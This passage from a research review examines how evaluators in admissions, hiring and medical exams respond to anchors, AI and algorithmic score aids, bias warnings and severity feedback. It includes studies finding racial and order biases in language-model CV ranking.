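Most theories of anchoring support recording a judgment before seeing the number, but the evaluator may then stick too closely to the first score. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested this with 108 computer science researchers, nearly all of them PhD students, who each reviewed an invented paper. Half saw a frozen version of an animated chart, which made the paper's method look almost useless. After they scored the paper, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, showed them the working chart and let them revise their scores. The other half saw the working chart from the start. Because reviewers could not blame the paper's authors for the fault, anchoring should be the reason if the first group's revised scores were lower than the second group's scores.

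| | Frozen chart, first score | Same people, after seeing the working chart | Working chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Score for the paper's evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Revised scores were close to those of reviewers who had seen the working chart from the start, and the differences could easily be chance. That is encouraging for the write-first procedure, though the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The chance that a randomly chosen reviewer from the working-chart group scored the paper higher overall than a randomly chosen reviser was 50 percent, with a margin of error from 40 to 61 percent. Reviewers who felt unsure of their judgment seemed to hold on to their first score, but each group had only 13 of them. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues also left other reviewers out of the experiment, and they suggest that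 people may defend a first score harder when colleagues can see it.

### Measured weights of advice

Most of these experiments record whether people changed their judgments, and fewer record by how much. In research on advice, mostly from other people, the average weight on the advice is about 0.30, meaning that people move about 30% of the way from their first estimate toward it. Algorithms seem to get more weight. Logg and others (2019) measured about 0.45, and Pálfi and others (2022) found about 0.54 among British family doctors who saw an AI's estimate of a patient's cancer risk.

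Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, give these figures for comparison with their own study of 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, they had only ten seconds.

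The mean weight was 0.51, using an adjusted version of the measure that divides the size of the expert's move by that move plus the remaining distance to the AI's number. This version can't fall below zero, even when an expert moves away from the AI. If an expert first says 40, the AI says 60, and two weeks later the expert says 30, the ordinary formula gives −0.5, but the adjusted one gives 10 / (30 + 10), or 0.25. Experts rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, so those who ignored the AI completely would still have a positive weight.

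Rosbach and colleagues also used a regression that accounts for direction, which gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the expert's earlier estimate 0.55. Even the 0.44 could be too high, because the AI and the expert's second look respond to the same image. If the first estimate was a slip, the second would tend to move toward the truth, and therefore toward a reasonably accurate AI, even without the AI's help. Comparison with a group that made both estimates unaided would have shown how much of the movement was due to the AI.

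| Who received the advice | Source of the advice | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in earlier advice research | Mostly other people | about 0.30 |
| Shu's online participants | Simple formula, under various labels | about 0.42, inferred from group averages |
| Logg and others' participants | Algorithm | about 0.45 |
| Pathology experts (Rosbach and colleagues) | AI model | 0.44 by regression, 0.51 by the adjusted formula |
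| Family doctors (Pálfi and others) | AI model | about 0.54 |

Leaving aside any error in the aid itself, weights in this range would remove roughly a third to a half of an evaluator's bias.

The pathologists' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 with the AI. But many medical decisions depend on a threshold, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the right side of 25 percent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, pathologists moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and created a new one in 38. An admissions office that checked only whether scores became more accurate on average could miss the same problem at its cut-off.

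Time pressure raised the weight, as estimated by regression, from 0.41 to 0.48. The ten-second limit did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it raised the average error in those cases from 19 points to 28.

### Aids with a bias of their own

An aid can consistently favour one group of candidates as well as make random errors. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how such an aid affects people's choices. In the experiment, 528 people in the United States had four minutes to choose three of five CVs for a job. Two candidates had names and memberships that suggested they were white, and two appeared to be Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All were men, and earlier raters had judged the four about equally qualified. The fifth CV was written for a different job, as a test of attention. Participants who picked only qualified candidates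 therefore had to choose two from one racial group and one from the other.

Each participant first chose without help and then saw recommendations in three more rounds. The researchers invented these recommendations, but set the "moderate" bias to match how three real language models had ranked the CVs. The table shows results for well-paid jobs such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst.

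| Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Share of choices with a white majority |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% |
| Equal | 49% |
| 74% (moderate bias) | 75% |
| 100% (severe bias) | 90% |
| 26% (moderate bias the other way) | 25% |
| 0% (severe bias the other way) | 9% |

People matched the moderate bias almost exactly. With severe bias in either direction, they moved about four fifths of the way from their unaided choices to the recommendations. For low-paid jobs, they moved between two thirds and three quarters of the way. These are group figures rather than strict weights of advice, but they are well above 0.5.

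The design explains some of this. Participants had to choose among four equally good candidates, so even a faint hint was a reason to prefer one, and following it appeared to have no downside. A recruiter comparing an excellent candidate with a poor one should be harder to sway, just as umpires' errors were concentrated on the pitches hardest to call. But competitive selection produces many near-ties, where an aid's bias could pass almost fully into the result. An individual evaluator would probably struggle to detect the bias, since each choice looks reasonable by itself.

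The AI's recommendations strongly influenced even people who rated them as poor. When the AI completely favoured non-white candidates, the share of these people's selections for well-paid jobs that had a white majority fell by about 45 percentage points. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Participants who took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing picked candidates who went against the stereotype about 13 percent more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

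This result is the opposite of Shu's, where a number that favored no group made people more consistent. The participants in the CV experiment treated the groups alike until they saw the recommendations, so there was no racial bias for an aid to remove, and a biased aid could only add some.

### Language models as evaluators

The bias in these recommendations was plausible. In earlier tests at the University of Washington, three language models from 2024 or before ranked CVs and favoured white-associated names 85 percent of the time and female-associated names 11 percent. More recently, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that models prefer applications written by particular AI models, whatever the candidate's quality. This matters because many applicants now use such models to write their applications.

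Models can also show order effects. *Invisible Filters* (2025), a study of cultural bias in hiring, cites an experiment by Puutio and Lin, who put 2,000 simulated applications through ChatGPT. They found that the order of the responses affected the outcome, and they also found a preference for elite education. The experiment doesn't show that a model marks a candidate down for following a strong one, as interviewers do.

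Past decisions can shape a model's later ones too. SocialTalent's *AI Doesn’t Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones*, a recruitment-industry article, describes a simulation in which language models hired from four fictional ethnic groups whose members were equally likely to succeed. The models still sorted the groups into different jobs, and their segregation score was about 65 percent higher than that of people in the original psychology experiment. OpenAI's o3 scored close to the maximum. Because the groups were fictional, the models could not have learned the stereotypes in training. A plausible explanation is that an early success with one group led a model to keep choosing it for that job without trying the others. This would be a kind of order effect, in which chance in the first few decisions influences the later ones.

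Unlike a person, a model can score each file in a fresh session, with no earlier candidates to compare against, which removes any effect of the order in which files are read. Institutions can also have it score the same file many times after different candidates, which would measure a contrast effect far more precisely than is possible with interview records. Neither step would remove a steady preference for certain names or writing styles, or an anchor inside the file, such as a famous university.

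### From the laboratory to the admissions office

When an experiment's questions have known answers, researchers can tell whether a person was right to follow advice. Selection decisions rarely have such answers. In Shu's task, which used real employees and a real measure of their behaviour, even a formula fitted to the data reached at most 0.45. Where evaluators disagree about what makes a good candidate, nobody can calculate how much weight an aid deserves. Wilson and colleagues made the candidates equal, so they could detect bias without deciding who should have won, but they could not test whether an aid helps people find the better candidate.

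Most of the participants were lay people with little at stake, and some paid little attention. In 15 percent of the CV trials, people chose the candidate whose CV described a different job. Wilson and colleagues excluded those trials, but inattentive participants are likely to rely on any recommendation they see.

Professionals would probably move less toward an outside number. Shu's participants with more hiring experience stayed further from the number, and the pathologists relied less on the AI as their experience rose, though they still gave it considerable weight. Resisting the number doesn't guarantee better judgment, since Shu's experienced participants were also slightly less accurate. A good aid may therefore help a committee of experienced reviewers less than the laboratory weights suggest, and a bad one may harm their decisions less.

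The amount of information also differs. Someone with ten seconds, or five personality scores, can form only a weak judgment to weigh against the number. A reader who spends half an hour on a file can form a much stronger one, and might reasonably give the same aid less weight. But a reader near the end of fifty files may have no more energy than a participant in a ten-second trial.

None of the experiments with aids varied whether a candidate followed a strong or weak one, or compared habitually strict judges with lenient ones. They measure how far people move toward a number, and the claim that an order effect shrinks by the same proportion comes from the model. Researchers could test this claim cheaply by randomising the order of the files and whether the aid appears, then checking whether the previous candidate affects the evaluation less when the aid is shown. The result could differ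 from the model's prediction if evaluators also compare the aid's numbers with each other, so that a 6 looks poor after a 9.

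## Trials of bias warnings and personal feedback

The aids in the laboratory experiments gave people information about each candidate. Evaluators who receive general warnings learn about common errors in judgment, while those who receive severity feedback learn about their own. In both cases, evaluators have to make any correction themselves.

### A briefing on contrast effects

The most direct test of a warning against an order effect comes from the German study grant, where a yes to one candidate lowered the next one's chance of a yes by about 6 percentage points. From January 2023, halfway through the 2022/23 season, the foundation gave its workshop organisers a passage on contrast effects to include in the evaluators' briefing. The passage stated that the effect had changed the foundation's own admissions, with 39 percent of candidates getting a yes when the previous candidate had got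 a no, and 33 percent when the previous candidate had got a yes. It also advised evaluators to focus on the selection criteria, review candidates in a different order when settling the final ratings, and recall the circumstances of each interview.

Radbruch and Schiprowski registered their plan for evaluating the change. Their simplest comparison is between workshops before and after January within the same season, covering 6,136 interviews at 78 workshops. But winter workshops may differ from autumn ones for reasons unrelated to the briefing. They therefore also used a *difference-in-differences* estimate, which takes the change from autumn to winter in 2022/23 and subtracts the corresponding change in the four seasons from 2013/14 to 2016/17, when nobody heard the warning. This estimate uses 33,106 interviews and assumes that the time of year made the same difference in both periods.

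Neither comparison showed a benefit, and the best estimates suggest that the order effect became slightly stronger. In the table, a positive change means a weaker order effect, and the range is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors.

| Measure | Comparison | Order effect without the briefing | Change after the briefing | 95% range | Change needed to halve the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
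| Yes votes (percentage points) | Within 2022/23 | −5.9 | −1.7 | −6.8 to +3.4 | +3.0 |
| Yes votes (percentage points) | Difference-in-differences | −5.5 | −0.9 | −6.6 to +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Ratings (standard deviations) | Within 2022/23 | −0.078 | −0.024 | −0.073 to +0.025 | +0.039 |
| Ratings (standard deviations) | Difference-in-differences | −0.085 | −0.014 | −0.067 to +0.039 | +0.043 |

Radbruch and Schiprowski conclude that the data rule out a cut of half or more, though not a smaller one. This holds narrowly for the ratings but not for the yes votes in the table, where the ranges include cuts of more than half. A cut of about a quarter is consistent with all four rows. A foundation that reads out a paragraph should therefore not expect it to solve the problem, but the trial doesn't show whether it helps a little.

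The estimate is also for a light intervention. It measures the effect of giving organisers the text, regardless of how well they delivered it or how closely evaluators listened.

Even an attentive evaluator would have had trouble acting on the warning. The order effect reversed only about 2.7 percent of the study grant's votes, or roughly one wrong vote per evaluator in every three workshops of twelve interviews each. Evaluators could not tell from the briefing which vote that was.

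### Emails to students and news about referees

Warnings seem to have worked better against gender and racial bias, in two settings outside admissions and hiring.

*Reducing discrimination in the field* (Boring and Philippe, 2021) reports an experiment at a selective French university where earlier research had found that students, especially men, rated female teachers lower than male ones. Female teachers' students did just as well in final exams, which a different teacher marked anonymously, so the lower ratings did not seem to reflect worse teaching. In autumn 2015, about 1,570 first-year students on seven campuses had to rate their seminar teachers online. About a week into the three-week rating period, the administration sent one of two emails to a random half of the students on five of the campuses.

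On three campuses, the email reminded students that a teacher's gender, age or ethnicity must not influence their ratings. On two others, it also included the evidence: among students with typical grades, a female teacher had a 30 percent chance of an "excellent" rating from students of either sex, while a male teacher had a 33 percent chance from female students and a 42 percent chance from male students. The last two campuses got no email.

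The reminder alone had no significant effect. With the evidence, ratings of female teachers rose by about 0.30 points on a four-point scale (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.52), and ratings of male teachers did not change significantly. The gap between ratings of male and female teachers on those two campuses fell from 0.19 to 0.10. Most of the change came from male students, whose average rating of women rose from 2.89 to 3.20. Women whose students did well in the final exam seemed to gain more than other women, though the difference was too small to be sure of. The higher ratings lasted into the spring semester, when the students had mostly different teachers.

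The comparison between the two emails is weaker than the comparison between the evidence email and no email. The difference between the two emails is not statistically significant for female teachers alone (p = 0.075), only when the analysis also uses male teachers as a comparison group (p = 0.03). With seven campuses, anything peculiar to one of them could also distort the result. Before the emails, the campuses that received the bare reminder had no clear gender gap, so the reminder had little bias to remove.

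The other case involves referees in the National Basketball Association (NBA). Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers had found that players got more fouls called against them when the refereeing crew was of a different race. In May 2007, the finding reached the front page of the New York Times, and star players and the league's commissioner commented on it. Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014) compared the seasons before and after the publicity in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*. In the four seasons before it, players received 0.230 more fouls per 48 minutes from a crew of another race than from one of their own, on an average of about 4.4. In the four seasons after it, the difference was almost exactly zero.

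The researchers checked whether changes inside the league could explain the drop in bias. NBA officials told them that the league had not discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives. The referees who left around that time had been no more biased than those who stayed, new referees were no less biased, and the share of mixed-race crews did not rise after 2007. The published version, *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), also mentions that players might have adjusted to the news. The study has no control group, since every referee could read the same newspapers. The estimate of the drop is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.130, and is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

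### Why awareness may have worked there

Evidence alone can't be what made the difference, because the study grant's evaluators also heard figures from their own organisation's records.

Publicity is one possible explanation. The national press had accused the referees' profession of bias, and anyone with the box scores could check for it the next season. Pope and colleagues leave open whether telling referees privately would have had the same effect. Fear of exposure can't explain the French students' behaviour, because they rated their teachers anonymously, but word of the evidence did spread. On the two campuses where some students were emailed the evidence, ratings of female teachers rose about as much among students who weren't sent the email as among those who were. Several students later recalled discussing it, and a feminist group posted the study on Facebook. The study grant evaluators,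 by contrast, heard the warning once and then interviewed alone.

It may also matter whom the bias harms. A student or a referee can see which group that is, and it is the same group every time. A contrast effect harms whoever happens to follow a strong candidate. These people have nothing else in common, nobody speaks for them, and most never learn what happened. An evaluator who hears about contrast effects also has less reason to feel accused than a student who reads that men like him mark women down.

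Gender bias is also simpler to correct than contrast. A student who believes the evidence can give a female teacher the benefit of the doubt. The French ratings suggest that students did this, since the whole effect came from teachers moving from "average" to "good". To correct for contrast, an evaluator has to adjust upward for one candidate and downward for the next. The size of each adjustment depends on how good the previous candidate was, which the evaluator has judged under the same bias.

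No one has varied these conditions separately, so they remain plausible guesses. The results may also differ less than they appear to. The referees' data are compatible with anything from no improvement to complete removal of the bias, and a reduction of about a quarter would fit both their data and the study grant data.

### Showing examiners their own severity

Figures on an evaluator's own scoring should be harder to dismiss than a general warning, and medical schools have tried showing them to examiners.

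Sturman and colleagues sent feedback to the sixteen family doctors who, as described earlier, had rated their own severity. Each received a summary of 18 months of marks, with the average, spread and range for every examiner. The summary identified examiners by code number, and each doctor knew only their own. The researchers then compared 240 marks from the two exams before the feedback with 240 from the two exams after it. Only eight of the doctors examined both before and after, and there was no control group.

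The doctors rated the feedback's usefulness at 4.3 out of 5 and wanted more of it. On one of the two types of case, the stricter examiners' marks rose by 0.37 on a seven-point scale, but the reported interval for this rise, 0.14 to 0.28, doesn't contain it, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. Some rise was likely even without feedback. Examiners look strict partly because they happened to get weak students, and they will tend to look more average with the next ones. Lenient examiners did not become significantly stricter, and the researchers found no effect of the feedback after allowing for the difficulty of the cases.

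Knowing how strict they are may not be enough to make examiners change their marking. After the feedback, the correlations between the examiners' self-rated strictness and their average marks went from positive to strongly negative (−0.52 and −0.80). On the scale Sturman and colleagues describe, accurate self-knowledge produces a negative correlation, so the examiners may have become much better judges of themselves, although Sturman and colleagues read the change as a loss of accuracy. Better self-knowledge would fit the survey, in which seven of fifteen respondents said they planned no change. One wondered whether more uniform marks would be more valid.

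Examiners' severity also changed over time. Their average marks in 2012 correlated only loosely with those in early 2013 (0.42 and 0.18 for the two types of case), so a report on the past 18 months may describe habits that an examiner no longer has.

*Impact of Structured Feedback on Examiner Judgements in Objective Structured Clinical Examinations* (Wong, Roberts and Thistlethwaite, 2020) covers 141 examiners at an Australian medical school. About eight weeks before the next year's final exam, each examiner received an emailed report showing the marks they had given, how these compared with other examiners' marks at the same station, and where their average fell among all 141. The researchers decided against a control group because withholding feedback could have affected real students' results.

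Of these examiners, 51 marked in both years. The variance from their overall severity fell from 7.91 to 5.09, or 36 percent, which Wong and colleagues cautiously present as a sign that feedback might work. But the variance from examiners being strict at one station and lenient at another rose from 0 to 2.68. The sum of the two fell only from 7.91 to 7.77, so examiners contributed almost as much unwanted variation as before. The estimate of exactly zero in the first year suggests that the analysis couldn't separate the two parts then, in which case much of the apparent improvement may only reflect a change in how the variance was divided between them. The share of the variance that reflected differences between students also fell, from 19.6 to 15.9 percent.

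In a follow-up by Wong and others, *Engaging clinical examiners with structured feedback to enhance assessment practices* (2022), examiners again called the feedback useful and said it helped them compare and reflect. Some found it hard to interpret, and some were confident, perhaps rightly, that they already marked appropriately.

### Raters of language tests

The best-designed trial of severity feedback comes from language testing. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, randomly assigned 93 people with no rating experience to receive individual feedback once, twice or not at all. Both feedback groups ended up with smaller differences in severity than the control group. Raters who got feedback twice also scored more consistently than those who got it once, measured by how closely each rater's scores matched the Rasch model's predictions. Two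 rounds also helped raters keep the improvement in severity.

| Study | Who received feedback | Control group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturman and colleagues | 16 family doctors, 8 of whom examined before and after | None | No effect after allowing for case difficulty |
| Wong and colleagues | 141 clinical examiners, 51 of whom examined in both years | None | Less variance from overall severity, but almost none removed in total |
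| Huang and Chen | Two of three groups among 93 novice raters | Yes, random | Smaller differences in severity |

Huang and Chen's raters were beginners, with no established habits and good reason to want to know the standard, so their results don't show that feedback works in general or that the medical studies were too weak to detect its effect. Studies of other raters have given mixed results. Ute Knoch reported in 2011 that raters valued individual feedback but did not change how they rated. Gillian Wigglesworth's raters in the 1990s did become less biased, but they also attended a group training session after receiving feedback, so either could have been responsible.

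Cathie Elder and others found in 2005 that individual feedback brought raters of written English closer together, but the raters also spread the candidates less widely, and the scores became less reliable overall. Raters who have just been told that they are out of line have reason to choose marks near the middle of the scale, which are the least likely to look odd in the next report. Suppose a strict rater gives a weak essay 2 and a good one 5, and a lenient rater gives the same essays 4 and 7. If feedback leads both raters to give 4 and 5, the good essay is only one point ahead instead of three, and a small slip by either rater can erase its lead.

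An admissions office that tries severity feedback should therefore check whether differences between applicants still show up in the scores as clearly as before. Comparing its reviewers' average scores would not show this.

### Charts of a reviewer's own patterns

Two software tools give reviewers feedback while they are still reading, when they can still change a score.

In *rutaBAGA*, Da, Bu and colleagues (2025) describe a system for reading applications that records how long a reviewer spends on each file. A summary page then charts the reviewer's time and ratings by the applicants' gender and race. They tested it with 75 people recruited online, who each rated twelve invented university applications, saw the charts, and could then revise their ratings. By design, the men, women and non-binary applicants were equally well qualified, as were the Black and white applicants.

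Nine of the 75 participants changed a rating, making 26 changes among 900 ratings. Average differences by gender and race hardly changed, but there was little to reduce because they were not significant before participants saw the charts. Some individuals did favour one group, but these biases partly cancelled out in the averages. People who more strongly associated Black with "bad" on a test of unconscious associations rated white applicants higher relative to Black ones. In the model, this racial gap differed by about 17 points out of 100 between the lowest and highest possible test scores.

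The charts did matter for a few people. One participant had rated men an average of 19 points higher than women and, after seeing this, changed the ratings so that women averaged about 3 points higher than men. Because the applications were matched, this was clearly an improvement, although it came mostly from marking the men down by about 20 points. A reviewer of real files could not know whether a similar gap came from bias or from real differences between the applicants. The experiment also had no group that revisited its ratings without seeing the charts, so some of the 26 changes may have come from a second look alone.

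Da and colleagues also deployed the system in a computer science department with 161 PhD applications. Eleven reviewers used it to rate applicants, but only five opened the summary page. Three of those five changed a total of six recommendations, two of which were changed by a co-author of the paper. Reviewers who ignored the charts said that they were busy or found the page overwhelming. After a redesign with text summaries and clearer instructions, 27 committee members used the page in later admission cycles. A legal obstacle may be harder to remove. Since the US Supreme Court ruled in 2023 against considering race as such in admissions, many committees hide race from reviewers. Da and colleagues suggest that some programs may want to analyse the patterns only afterwards, when reviewers can no longer correct anything.

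The charts don't address order effects or severity. BiasEye, a system by Liu and colleagues, comes closer to doing so because it looks for inconsistent scores whatever their cause. In its test, 20 people, most of them master's students, acted as assistants screening 40 real applications for a laboratory. Half saw statistics on the whole group of applicants while they read. In a second phase, everyone got a summary page showing the scores a model predicted they would give. The researchers analysed data from 18 participants, nine in each group.

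The people who saw the statistics revised their scores more often in the first phase and less often in the second. Liu and colleagues take the extra revisions as a sign that these people had noticed inconsistencies, and the later decrease as a sign that they had already fixed them. This may be right, but the claim that the tool helps is hard to disprove if both more revisions and fewer count as evidence for it. Neither count shows whether the revised scores were better, and the researchers couldn't check because they had no reliable record of which applicants deserved to get in.

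They also found that people with the statistics agreed more closely on the strongest applicants. This finding has the same ambiguity, since people who see the same numbers may agree simply by following them. The participants also reported more confidence in their results and less mental effort, which is welcome if the results improved but worrying otherwise.

When choosing examples from which the model would learn their preferences, 13 of 19 participants left out the first five to ten applicants because they felt they had judged those applicants more strictly or leniently. People can apparently notice that their standard shifted at the start of a pile, but this does not show that they can correct for it. The test also did not measure whether the preceding file affected a score.

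### Why hiring gives evaluators so little feedback

All of this feedback compares evaluators with their colleagues, their own past scores or an even split between groups. Employers would rather tell interviewers which of their judgments were wrong. Cameras can give baseball umpires this information after every game, but in hiring and admissions it comes late and covers only some of the candidates.

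Reviewers find it harder to learn from their decisions when the outcomes are delayed. A professor who reads PhD applications this winter will learn only after several years how the admitted students do in research, and by then will have read hundreds more files and forgotten why each one seemed promising. A student's performance also depends on their supervisor, funding and luck, and several people contributed to the decision to admit them. Liu and colleagues note that screening predicts later results too poorly for reviewers to develop accurate intuitions from experience.

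The missing candidates are a more serious problem, because they bias the feedback itself. Suppose a reviewer accepts 30 of 100 applicants, and 24 of the 30 do well. This 80 percent success rate suggests good judgment, but it would be the same whether 10 or 50 of the 70 rejected applicants would have done well too. The reviewer hears about the six mistaken acceptances but never about a mistaken rejection. Someone who tries to learn from this record will become stricter, since accepting only the 15 safest applicants would probably raise the success rate further. Such feedback could therefore produce the severity that an institution hopes to correct. To learn about the rejected applicants, an institution would have to follow their careers elsewhere or admit some people it would normally reject.

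Personal feedback on order effects does not require knowing who would have succeeded, but it requires more decisions than most evaluators ever make. An institution could estimate how much a yes lowers an evaluator's next chance of a yes by comparing that evaluator's decisions after a yes with those after a no. The standard error of this comparison is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of consecutive pairs. Twelve interviews give eleven pairs and a standard error of 30 percentage points, while the effect in the study grant is about 6 points. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 1,100 pairs, or a hundred workshops of twelve interviews each. Even for a reviewer who reads fifty files in a season, as in the program that Echterhoff and colleagues studied, the standard error would be 14 points. The running estimate that they suggested showing to reviewers would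 be mostly noise unless it drew on the records of many colleagues, and it would then reflect little of the individual reviewer's own behavior.

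## Field evidence on scores and statistics shown to admissions officers and recruiters

Evaluators who get feedback on their past scores still have to work out the correction for each applicant. A score displayed next to the application gives them part of that correction, if they pay attention to it. In laboratory studies, people typically moved their judgments between a third and a half of the way toward such a number. Admissions officers and recruiters may respond differently, because they know more about each applicant than most laboratory participants did and their decisions have real consequences.

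### Two models in one admissions office

The largest trial with admissions officers took place at the highly selective US university whose 1-to-10 admissions score was described in the first section. During the pandemic, the university had stopped requiring standardised test scores while applications rose. It wanted the score to help officers decide which files to read early and avoid overlooking strong applicants. The score was never used to admit or reject anyone automatically. Lee and colleagues studied it in the regular admissions round of 2022.

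Knowingly showing officers a score that was too low would have been unfair, so the researchers built two models using the same method and the same information from the application form. One was trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. Given one past applicant who got in and one who didn't, the models ranked the successful one higher about 87 and 88 percent of the time. But they gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants, and those scores were two points apart on average. The researchers then randomly chose which model's score the officers saw.

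Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted 4.4 percent when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one, a difference of 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33). Lee and colleagues conclude that admissions decisions are "largely invariant" to which score officers see.

The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. On a base of 4.0 percent, that covers anything from a 6 percent fall in an applicant's chances to a 27 percent rise. If the true effect were at the top of the interval, the choice of model would have decided the outcome for about 150 people, at a university that admitted about 1,060 from this pool. The trial shows that officers did not simply copy the score, but "largely invariant" is a stronger claim than the interval supports.

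Any influence should be easier to see when the two scores are far apart. Lee and colleagues break the results down by the size of the gap and find no consistent pattern, but their breakdown contains a sign error. In the rows where the first model gave the higher score, the listed effects have the opposite sign from the one implied by the admission rates beside them. The rates match the overall result, so the signs must be wrong. The table below uses the rates and combines the cases where either model gave the higher score.

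| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Effect of showing the higher score (percentage points) | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +2.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1,156 | +0.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 462 | −4.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 164 | +1.2 | 2.1 |

Few officers would care much about a one-point gap. For gaps of two to six points, showing the higher score raised admissions from about 3.1 to 4.2 percent, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the effect is real, it improved an applicant's chances by about a third. This evidence is weaker than the overall estimate because it comes from splitting the data after seeing the results. The five-point row also shows a large effect in the opposite direction, although that row includes only about a dozen admitted applicants.

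Lee and colleagues also looked at applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, since these applicants had the best chances and the score could have affected them most. They report an effect of −0.5 points, which becomes +0.5 with the signs corrected. With about 3,500 applicants, the standard error is about one point, so a small effect in either direction is possible here too.

### What a trial without a no-score group can show

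Every applicant in this trial had a score, so the trial compares one score with another and doesn't measure the effect of having a score. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.75, so an applicant with a 9 from one model usually had a similar score from the other. Officers may have relied heavily on what the two scores had in common, but the trial could not detect this because that part was the same whichever score they saw.

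For the same reason, the trial cannot show whether a score reduces bias. If an officer marked down every applicant who followed a strong one by the same amount, with or without a score on the screen, that officer's decisions would look just like the ones Lee and colleagues recorded.

The researchers give two possible explanations for the small effect. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have given it considerable weight but ignored differences of a point or two as too small to matter. In the second case, an officer would react to a 9 where they had expected a 3, but the two models rarely disagreed by that much.

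### School and neighbourhood statistics

Bastedo, Bell and colleagues, in *Admitting Students in Context* (2022), tested a page of statistics called the Environmental Context Dashboard and included a comparison without it. The dashboard rates the disadvantage of an applicant's school and neighbourhood from 1 to 100, and compares the applicant's score on the SAT, the US admissions test, with those of earlier students at the same school. It is meant to correct for *correspondence bias*, the tendency to attribute results to people's character or talent even when their circumstances made those results easier or harder to achieve.

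Admissions officers at eight universities reviewed about 18,000 real applications from earlier years. The researchers chose borderline applicants, for whom extra information might change the recommendation. Each officer saw a random selection of files with the dashboard and the rest without it, and no officer reviewed a file they had judged the first time.

On average, the dashboard did not change whom officers favoured. In the original admissions round, ten more points of disadvantage were associated with about 6 percent higher odds of a recommendation to admit, after adjusting for test scores and other characteristics. In the experiment, they were associated with about 12 percent higher odds for files without the dashboard and 9 percent for files with it. Officers had become more favourable to disadvantaged applicants even when they could not see the statistics.

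Bastedo and colleagues attribute this to the briefing before the experiment, which stressed the importance of context. Officers could find clues to that context in essays, recommendation letters and their own knowledge of the school. The low stakes may also have mattered, since recommending a poorer student in an experiment costs the university no financial aid. In addition, seven of the eight universities included the dashboard in at least three quarters of the files, so officers who had just seen a run of dashboards may have started looking for the same information in files without one. If so, the comparison understates the dashboard's effect.

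The dashboard did seem to matter for applicants from schools that send few students to the university. With the dashboard, they gained about 2 percentage points for each 100 SAT points by which they beat the 75th percentile at their school. It made no difference for applicants from schools the officers knew well.

The dashboard didn't help everyone from an unfamiliar school. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that it helped only applicants who scored about 190 points or more above their school's 75th percentile, slightly more than the average margin for this group, and hurt the rest. An applicant who only matched the 75th percentile and had a 43 percent chance without the dashboard would have dropped to about 38 percent with it.

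The other gain was at the four universities with the least formula-driven admissions, where the dashboard made officers more favourable to applicants from disadvantaged places. For someone at the 75th point on the disadvantage scale, the estimates imply that the dashboard raised the odds of a recommendation by about a third, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 57 percent. This result was significant only at the 10 percent level. It was one of eight such comparisons across types of school and university, and if the dashboard had no effect, at least one of the eight would still reach that level more than half the time. The finding for unfamiliar schools is more convincing because it was significant at the 5 percent level and because officers had the most to learn there. Three of the seven researchers worked for the College Board, which makes the dashboard.

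An earlier experiment with 311 admissions officers found a much larger effect. Officers who got more detailed information about the applicant's school were 26 to 28 percent more likely to admit a low-income applicant. But the experiment used invented applications. Real files already contain some of the same information, so a dashboard adds less to them.

Officers also recommended fewer applicants in the experiment (42 percent) than in the original round (48 percent). Bastedo and colleagues suggest that officers may have had their university's usual admission rate in mind. If so, they applied a rate meant for the whole pool to a batch of only borderline cases, a form of narrow bracketing that neither figure on the dashboard would correct.

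### Formulas instead of judgment

Universities and employers could let a score make the decision instead of showing it to evaluators. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), pooled studies that compared formulas with people who combined information in their heads. They measured *validity*, the correlation between a prediction and what the person later achieved, such as supervisors' ratings or college grades. The formulas predicted both work and academic outcomes better, even when compared with experts who knew the job and the organisation well. For job performance, the formulas' validity was more than 50 percent higher, which would raise a correlation of 0.3 to above 0.45.

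*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), an earlier and broader review of predictions about health and behaviour, found a smaller advantage for formulas. It estimated that they were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and substantially better in a third to a half of the studies. The two reviews' percentages measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

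A formula that weighs test scores and grades the same way every time has no contrast effect and is no stricter on some days than on others. But these reviews compare a formula with a person deciding without one, and most institutions want a person to decide after seeing the formula's result. How much of the formula's advantage remains depends on the cases in which that person overrules it.

### Managers who overrule a job test

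Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for one kind of simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An outside company provided an online test that labelled each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the colour but left the decision to them.

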